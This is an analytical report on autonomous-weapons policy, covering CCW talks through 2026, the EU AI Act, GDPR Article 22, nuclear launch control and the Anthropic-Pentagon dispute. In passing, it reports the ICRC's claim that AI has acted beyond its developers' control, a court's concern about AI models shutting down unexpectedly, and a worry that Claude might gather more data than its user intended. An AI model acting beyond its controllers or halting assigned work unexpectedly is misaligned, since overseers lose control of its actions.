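Campaigners cite polls partly because the Martens Clause appeals to the public conscience. Governments can ignore public opinion, though some evidence suggests that it influences them. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing poll results changed senior politicians' views and public resistance made military officers more cautious about recommending force. But Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports substantial differences between what elites and the public will accept. After the First World War, Americans sent letters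 in favour of limits on submarines, but their government ignored those limits in the Second.

Governments can also influence public opinion. When the Biden administration decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, more Democrats came to support the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans were against it. Many people probably judged the weapon by what they thought of the president.

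## What has become of the dignity argument in the treaty talks?

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who was then a UN special rapporteur, brought the dignity objection to governments in the spring of 2013, in a report to the UN Human Rights Council on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. Much of the report dealt with whether robots could tell civilians from soldiers and who would answer for their mistakes. But Heyns also asked whether machines should choose whom to kill even if they could do it lawfully, a question he returned to in 2017. He urged states to suspend testing, producing and using these weapons until they had agreed on rules.

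Heyns added that machines lack morality and mortality, and that this was among the reasons states had banned landmines. The mine treaty's preamble refers to the people mines kill and maim but does not give this reason.

### From human rights to the laws of war

That November governments took up the subject in the CCW, and the change of forum affected which arguments counted. Human rights lawyers are used to arguing from dignity, but many CCW delegates are arms-control diplomats and military lawyers. The treaty's full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", both harm-based objections.

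According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met every year since. The group drew up ten guiding principles in 2018, and the CCW's members adopted them in 2019 along with an eleventh. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, that states should review new weapons for legality, and that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

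None of the eleven principles mentions dignity. An introductory sentence calls for "relevant ethical perspectives" to guide the group's work but doesn't specify which ones. One principle warns against anthropomorphising the weapons, which creates a difficulty for Heyns's argument. If a machine cannot decide anything, it is harder to object that a machine decided to kill, because the natural reply is that the commander made the decision.

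### How the ICRC's reasons changed

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011 and has pressed for limits since 2015. In 2018 it published a report on the ethics of these weapons that discussed human dignity at length. In a May 2021 position paper, it asked for binding rules for the first time, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its reasons were "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and the need to protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight.

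In its October 2025 paper on international humanitarian law, the ICRC again asked for the ban, but this time it left ethics outside the paper's scope, along with accountability, the Martens Clause, human rights law and the danger that the weapons would spread. It added that states must address the ethical concerns as well as the legal ones. The paper cites Heyns's 2013 report only in a footnote, as a source on human rights law.

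The following August the ICRC sent the GGE a shorter document, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), with three reasons for the ban:

- It is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering soldiers.
- Police and other security forces might use them, which would probably violate human rights law.
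- Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might get hold of them.

All three are about harm or existing law. Ethics appears in the paper only in passing, in a phrase about "humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns".

The ICRC also proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used so that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers them, or whose target profile represents a person. The first part comes almost word for word from the definition of a mine in the Ottawa Convention. This is an example of what Price calls grafting, and states had adopted the mine ban because of the harm mines cause.

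This sequence looks like a retreat from the moral argument, but the ICRC may have left ethics out of the 2025 paper because it wrote that paper to support the discussions of international humanitarian law. That wouldn't explain the August paper, in which the ICRC brought back two of the subjects it had set aside, human rights law and the spread of the weapons, but gave ethics no similar role.

The audience probably explains more. On 25 August 2026, the same month as the working paper, the president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General warned in a joint appeal that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", the Associated Press reported. So the ICRC still makes the moral claim when it addresses political leaders and the public. In the working paper, it argued from law to a group of legal and military experts who had to agree unanimously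 on every paragraph and had spent three years discussing how existing law applies.

### Campaigners and "digital dehumanisation"

Stop Killer Robots has its own version of the dignity argument, which it calls digital dehumanisation. On its website, the phrase refers to the way technology reduces human value. The idea is that software turns people into data and then acts on the data, by refusing someone a benefit, flagging them to the police or killing them. On this view, an autonomous weapon is the extreme case of something that already happens to people in peacetime.

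The comparison with civilian software gives the campaign allies among people who care about policing, racism or the technology industry and have never thought about arms control. But the campaign combines an objection about dignity, that the weapons reduce a person to data, with one about harm, that they could reinforce racial bias, for example by misidentifying some groups more often than others. Better training data could partly answer the objection about harm. The comparison also carries little weight in the CCW, where delegates discuss armed conflict.

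In May 2025 the Stop Killer Robots campaign still used the word "dignity" when it spoke to governments. Its statement to a UN meeting in New York, *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), praised Austria's 2024 conference in Vienna for showing the will to set legal limits that "preserve human dignity". UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same meeting that life-or-death decisions could not be left to machines, according to Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025).

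The word "dignity" does not appear in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign's briefing for the decisive talks in Geneva. In it, the campaign calls weapons that target people a "critical ethical and legal issue" that states have not addressed. It also complains that the talks now concentrate on compliance with the law, which risks playing down the wider importance of human control. Bonnie Docherty did not mention dignity either when she addressed the GGE for Human Rights Watch on 1 September. She said that the draft should cover weapons that target people, but that this could "wait for negotiations" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Four days before the November conference opened, Human Rights Watch warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*,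 2026).

So in the year that mattered most, the campaigners did roughly the opposite of what Rosert and Sauer had advised. They wanted states to accept the existing draft as a basis for negotiation and feared that reopening the hardest question would cause the draft to fail.

### What the drafts kept

From 2024 the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a list of possible elements of an agreement that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention dignity and does not ban weapons that target people. It prohibits using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or have effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

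The dignity argument may have left traces in three places. One is a paragraph that repeats the Martens Clause, which Human Rights Watch has used to argue for dignity. But the CCW's preamble has contained almost the same sentence since 1980, so repeating it committed nobody to anything new.

A second is a measure that states "should" take, under which a human being in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations with "due regard for ethical considerations". The draft doesn't specify what those considerations are or what should happen if a lawful attack violates them.

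The third is the demand for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the nearest the talks have come to the principle that a person must decide. In the draft, however, this judgement and control is meant to ensure that armies use the weapons lawfully. If a machine came to obey the law as reliably without human judgement, the stated reason for requiring it would disappear. This is the technological fix that worried Rosert and Sauer. On Heyns's view, a person would have to be involved however well the machine performed.

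The December draft also contained a provision that might have protected soldiers from autonomous weapons. Under it, states should limit these weapons to a defined area and "restrict their use to military objects". Read literally, that would rule out using them against people. But the stated reason was to reduce harm to civilians and their property, so the draft's closest thing to a rule against targeting people was not based on soldiers' dignity.

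### What disappeared in 2026

The July 2026 draft no longer contained that restriction. In its August paper on the draft, the ICRC objects to the removal and asks states to restore the restriction as a limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The July draft must still have contained the phrase about ethical considerations, since Human Rights Watch welcomed it on 1 September.

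The last week of talks began on 31 August. That Thursday, the chair presented a revised draft and explained his changes, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph that told states not to make, buy, store or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining draft the minimum basis for going further.

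The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of Friday 4 September. Delegates assessed it the following week at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the chair calling the outcome "a monumental result". Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama's delegate listed ethical considerations among the report's gaps. If she was right, the only explicit mention of ethics in the draft's operative measures was removed in the week the group adopted its report.

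A small change in word order seems to have survived. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to ensure that "human" applied to both "judgment" and "control". Afterwards the American and Turkish delegates referred to the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment". In that order, the control need not be human and could consist of limits that engineers built into the weapon months earlier. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event held that week by a peace organisation and a German foundation, whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

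According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate of Türkiye, which makes armed drones, said before the vote that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law. She added that they did not require constant direct human control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

That week the states agreed on a working definition of the weapons, which matters for the dignity argument although nobody presented it that way. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. According to the chair, it covers a weapon if the people planning the attack have chosen only a category of targets and the machine picks the individual ones. It does not cover a weapon if the planners have themselves chosen a specific target or group of targets, such as a particular enemy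 formation.

The arguments about dignity had left a scale of how specifically a commander chooses targets, from one man in one building to anyone carrying a rifle in a province, with no obvious place to draw a line. The diplomats drew one somewhere between choosing a particular formation and choosing a type of target. The reduced version of Asaro's argument would put the line in about the same place, since a commander who picks out a formation has made a decision about those people. But the line only defines which weapons the talks cover, and an army may still use those weapons if it can do so lawfully.

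### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference had to decide what to do with the GGE's elements, and governments arrived with incompatible proposals. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 set out these proposals from the conference papers in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
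| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead wanted a year of negotiation, and argued that the open questions belonged there and not in another round of discussion.

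Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. At the conference, according to Jurist, it also raised procedural objections. The members could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and they dropped the preamble from their final declaration.

The states did agree that the GGE should draft an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028, setting out how the principles of international humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states can put them into practice. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Since that recommendation also requires consensus, either the United States or Russia can block it. The previous mandate had asked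 only for "elements" of an instrument, and the Swiss government called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the decision and repeated its call for a ban on weapons that target people. It also gave a newer reason for urgency, saying that AI has shown signs of acting beyond the control of its developers and users.

By then the campaign's count of 98 states in favour of binding rules was well known. Its August briefing counts 130 by including every country that has ever expressed support. According to the briefing, Article 8 of the CCW lets any member propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference open to all states if 65 of the 128 members agree. States have not used this procedure, though the 98 could already have done so if they are committed to binding rules. Scholars disagree on whether such a conference could adopt a protocol over an objection.

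Supporters openly say they hesitate because they want the major military powers to take part in the talks. In September, South Africa's delegate asked for a negotiating mandate and, in the same speech, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea's delegate made a similar plea.

### The General Assembly

On 29 October 2026 the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's members to move on to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier 156 states had backed a milder text, which, according to Stop Killer Robots, asked the members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

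A government gives up little by voting for such a resolution, and the 163 that voted for negotiations were not voting for a ban. India's delegate, for instance, wanted more time for discussion in Geneva.

Ethics has a more secure place in the Assembly than in the CCW. The Assembly's consultations on the weapons in May 2025 included a session on ethical considerations alongside sessions on law, security, technology and humanitarian questions, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows. Austria introduced the first of the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and hosted the Vienna conference that the campaign praised in terms of dignity. The Holy See, which belongs to the CCW but has no vote in the Assembly, makes the dignity argument most directly. Pope Francis told the G7 summit in June 2024 that human dignity depended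 on proper human control over the choices AI programs make, and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

The resolutions are not based on dignity, though. The 2023 resolution lists humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, in that order, and then warns about arms races and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

Even at the Human Rights Council, where Heyns began, the emphasis has shifted to mass killing. In June 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked the Council for urgent regulation to keep the weapons from becoming a "licence for atrocity crimes", according to BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026).

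### Framing, veto or military interest?

The dignity argument probably did not fade mainly because the concept is too vague for a treaty, as critics such as Pop would say. If it had, proposals based on harm should have done much better, but they did only somewhat better. They did so because delegates could present them, including the prohibition on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate, as restatements of existing law. Supporters of dignity had no existing rule against killing by machine to restate.

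But harm-based proposals failed too whenever they would have bound armies to something new. The ICRC did not rely on dignity to defend its proposed ban on targeting people, and the group still left it out. The restriction to military objects, which was meant to protect civilians, was also dropped. The ICRC says that a specific ban on unpredictable weapons, the most purely harm-based proposal, had broad support but was left out of the final text. Governments that rejected all of these proposals were unlikely to be persuaded by a better argument.

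The consensus rule clearly weakened the text, since the chair removed whatever any delegation refused to accept, but it can't be the whole explanation. The same rule was in force in 1995, when states banned blinding lasers after a single opponent changed its mind. The UN General Assembly has no such rule, yet it has not put dignity into its resolutions. Their sponsors wanted as many votes as possible, however, and may have worded them accordingly.

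Military interest best explains the difference from 1995. The Pentagon had no requirement for a blinding laser, but the United States, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye all expect a great deal from autonomy. The consensus rule allowed two or three of these states to decide the outcome for everyone. This explains why there is no treaty, but not why even governments and campaigners who want one stopped arguing from dignity in Geneva. They seem to have stopped because they were trying to reach agreement with states that would discuss only existing law.

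Rosert and Sauer predicted that arguing from law and harm would give opponents a ready answer. The United States and Russia now officially say, much as Arkin does, that autonomous weapons can make war less dangerous for civilians. Nothing suggests that either country would have accepted a treaty if campaigners had denied them this answer, but it lets them oppose one in the language of humanitarian law.

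There is also some doubt that stronger moral condemnation would help. India's delegate told the September meeting that "Stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided", and research on stigma gives campaigners some reason for caution. The political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen found in *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014) that states respond to stigma differently. Postwar Germany accepted it and reformed, Austria rejected it when other European governments shunned its coalition in 2000, and Cuba turned it into a source of pride. Rochelle Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), on human rights, argues that condemnation from a rival often provokes defiance, while criticism from a friend is more effective but rarer. Neither study is about weapons, but if Terman's argument applies to them, European condemnation would do little to move Russia and might do more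 to move the United States.

The history of gas suggests the opposite, because its stigma built up over decades and affected governments that had once used it. But diplomats had first singled out gas as a distinct category. The definition that states adopted in September covers ship defences, radar-hunting munitions and other systems that many supporters of a treaty already own, and those supporters will not call their own air defences shameful. A stigma would need a narrower target, and the obvious one is weapons that hunt people. In 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use except landmines, so governments would have given up almost nothing by condemning them then. The reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, if it happened, came three years later. When the GGE starts drafting on 1 March 2027, it will work from elements that do not mention weapons that hunt people.

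## Do limits on AI outside weapons treaties rest on dignity or on harm?

Diplomats in Geneva are still arguing over autonomous weapons, but lawmakers and companies elsewhere have already limited what AI may do. The European Union bans some uses, several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions, and AI companies have refused some military work. Most of these limits have published reasons, and some have already come under pressure, so they offer another way to compare dignity with harm as grounds for limiting AI.

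### The European bans and the European duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose. It bans a few practices. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, if they meet requirements for documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

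*Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight original bans with examples. Three prohibit harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, and social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated situations. The other five prohibit predicting crime from someone's personality, collecting faces from the internet for databases, reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as religion from people's bodies, and live facial recognition by police in public places.

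In the preamble to the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 28*, lawmakers called the banned practices "particularly harmful and abusive" and said that they contradict respect for human dignity, freedom and equality. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic commentary, takes this to mean that any use of such systems puts fundamental rights and the Union's values at risk.

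The articles of the EU AI Act depend much more on harm than on dignity. The ban on manipulation applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so a program that tricked people into eating more vegetables would probably be legal. One of the Bundesnetzagentur's examples is an AI toy that talks children into dangerous challenges. For emotion recognition, the preamble mentions both the unequal power of employers and employees and the doubtful science behind the software, though the second reason would no longer apply if the science improved.

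The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, as planned. The duties for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

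Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The second ban depends on consent, so nobody has to show that a particular image injured anyone. That brings it close to a dignity-based rule, although the victims of such images often suffer obvious harm.

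Lawmakers extended the part of the EU AI Act they had justified by dignity and delayed the part they had justified by risk. This can be explained by practical concerns, so it may not support Rosert and Sauer's advice to campaigners. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards before the duties began. A company can stop scoring citizens without a standard, but it needs one to know how to prove that its hiring software is accurate enough. The duties are also expensive for many firms, while few wanted to defend social scoring in public.

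Human oversight is one of the postponed duties. Its stated purpose in the act is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, though it sounds like the principle that a person should decide. Geneva's drafters similarly treated human control as a means of obeying existing law.

### A right not to be judged by software alone

An older European rule comes closer to the objection to machine killing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of a credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. The right applies whether or not the software judged the applicant correctly.

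The idea dates from the 1970s. A French law of 1978 stopped courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour on automated processing, and a European directive of 1995 extended the principle to other decisions. The European Commission had argued that officials would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective answer and so give up their responsibility. Its worry, much like Saxon's about soldiers, was about what happens to the person who should be deciding. The GDPR's preamble adds concerns about errors and discrimination, which are harms.

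However, the exceptions cover many of the cases people care about. A company may let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, and a government may authorise automated decisions by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In practice the article often works as a right of appeal. The word "solely" also lets a firm avoid the article by having an employee approve the software's recommendation, although regulators expect that employee to have real influence over the outcome.

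The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this loophole in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Lawmakers, however, have been moving to loosen the rules. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions with safeguards, while keeping the stricter rule for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed.

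The principle has therefore lasted for decades without stopping the spread of automated decisions. It also relies on correcting decisions afterwards, as when a bank reconsiders a refused loan. That would make it a poor model for weapons, because people killed in a drone strike cannot contest the decision.

### Nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control that decision. Congress then made it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Russia has not publicly made the same promise. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, though duty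 officers reportedly remain part of it.

These governments said little about why. The American account of the Lima meeting pairs the sentence with a call to consider the risks of military AI carefully. People who argue for the rule usually point to false alarms, which is an argument from harm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was mistaken. The dignity objection gives little reason to prefer a human decision here, because a nuclear weapon kills a city's people without regard to who they are, whether a president or a program launched it. Leaders also have an obvious interest in keeping this power for themselves.

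In the nuclear case, a harm-based objection is hard to refute. Engineers can test whether a drone recognises tanks by trying it on thousands of them, but they cannot test a launch system on thousands of real nuclear attacks, and a single mistake could kill millions of people. Better technology is unlikely to satisfy anyone who worries about such an error, so the objection could last as long as one based on principle.

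The nuclear powers have given up little by making this commitment, however, because none of them is known to want software to make the decision. Outsiders also cannot check whether they keep it. And it allows AI to analyse the warning data and suggest responses, so a president with a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve a recommendation, like an employee who approves a credit score.

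### Google's pledge

According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, Google adopted its AI principles in 2018 after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that it then declined to renew. It promised not to build weapons designed to hurt people, or surveillance that violated international norms.

Google's former pledge not to pursue AI weapons ruled them out however accurate they were, but its wording also appealed to harm. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reports that the pledge listed weapons among technologies likely to cause "overall harm", which suggests weighing harm against benefit.

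Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) reports that Google's executives described a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. According to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025), they also said the technology had evolved since 2018. They did not say that weapons had become less harmful. Other considerations outweighed the old objection, as they did for the states that left the mine treaty. In its new principles, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight", but Google decides what is appropriate.

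### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company never promised to stay out of military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. The terms always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

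In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to comply.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and gave a different reason for each limit. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department on making it more reliable. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the next day, again objects to the weapons because the models are too unreliable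 and to the surveillance because it violates fundamental rights.

In a forum discussion of the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), a commenter called quinn described its position on weapons as "not wrong but early", which seems right. Amodei said the weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet, a condition that somebody could one day meet, though he did not say how reliable a model would have to be. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", but one of those values could be a refusal to sell an unsafe product, which would not stop the company from selling a safe one.

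Some of Anthropic's supporters objected on firmer grounds than the company did. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), fourteen scholars who filed a court brief on its side, wrote that the Church opposes autonomous weapons on principle, whereas Anthropic's stance rested on the current limits of the technology. In their view, a just war requires human judgement about each particular use of force, which pattern matching cannot supply. In the Future of Life Institute's *Tegmark statement on DoW ultimatum* (2026), the campaigner Max Tegmark called the weapons and the surveillance "affronts to our dignity and liberty". He praised Anthropic for defending the principle that AI should never kill without meaningful human control, though Amodei had not gone that far.

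Better models affect Anthropic's two limits in opposite ways. They weaken the case against the weapons and strengthen the case against the surveillance, because Amodei's fear is that powerful AI can combine scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. (In private he also raised a reliability problem with surveillance, that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.)

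The government's case was about who decides how the military uses Claude. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. The government never argued that Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. According to AP's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

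A serious argument against letting suppliers set limits is that an army cannot safely depend on a company that might object in the middle of a battle, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, complains of the "operational uncertainty" created when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic answered that it accepted the department's right to make military decisions and would help it move to another supplier. The court found that the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut it down once it was installed.

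Parnell's denial covers less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can meet that requirement by assessing the situation and launching a weapon that then picks its own targets. Such a weapon is fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense, even though it has human involvement in the Pentagon's sense. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January memo had apparently dropped this requirement, but the Congressional Research Service still described it as part of the directive in April.

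On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage American systems. The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority gave weight to the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States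 Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. Both rulings concern the extent of the government's powers, and neither settles whether AI should choose whom to kill.

Anthropic kept both limits and says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its refusal has had less effect on the Pentagon, which by September was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). One response in Congress is to make such limits law. The summary in *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, justifies the provision on autonomous lethal weapons by the need for human accountability, which depends on neither the machine's accuracy nor its victim's dignity.

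### Comparing the limits

| Limit | Stated ground | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act bans | Dignity and rights in the preamble, mostly harm in the articles | On time, since extended |
| AI Act high-risk duties | Risks to health, safety and rights | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Human responsibility, error | In force with wide exceptions, looser in Britain |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Catastrophic risk (?) | No known breach, impossible to check |
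| Google's weapons pledge | Harm | Dropped after about seven years |
| Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons | Unreliability | Kept under pressure |
| Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance | Rights and democratic values | Kept under pressure |

The two Anthropic limits make the cleanest comparison, because the company defended both against the same customer in the same week. It based one on unreliability and the other on principle, and it kept both. If the grounds for a limit matter, the difference should appear later, when someone can show that a model is reliable enough and Anthropic has to decide whether to keep the first limit.

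The reason a company gives for limiting weapons work explains little by itself about whether it keeps the limit. Google and Anthropic both objected to weapons because of harm, but Google withdrew its pledge without facing any public ultimatum, while Anthropic kept its limit when the government threatened its business. The companies' leaders and commercial interests probably explain more of this difference than the wording of their limits does.

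Legal form doesn't explain which limits have lasted either. Google could delete its pledge from a web page, whereas changing the AI Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Yet those two bodies postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in the same regulation that extended its bans. The limits that have survived best, including the one on nuclear launch, mostly forbid things that few powerful people wanted to do, as the ban on blinding lasers did.

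The European bans are also less than two years old, and the mine treaty lasted much longer than that before any member left. Facial recognition may be their first hard test, because police forces do want it. Lawmakers anticipated this demand, so although they banned live facial recognition in public places in the name of dignity, they let governments authorise the police to use it to find kidnapping victims, prevent terrorist attacks and catch people suspected of serious crimes.
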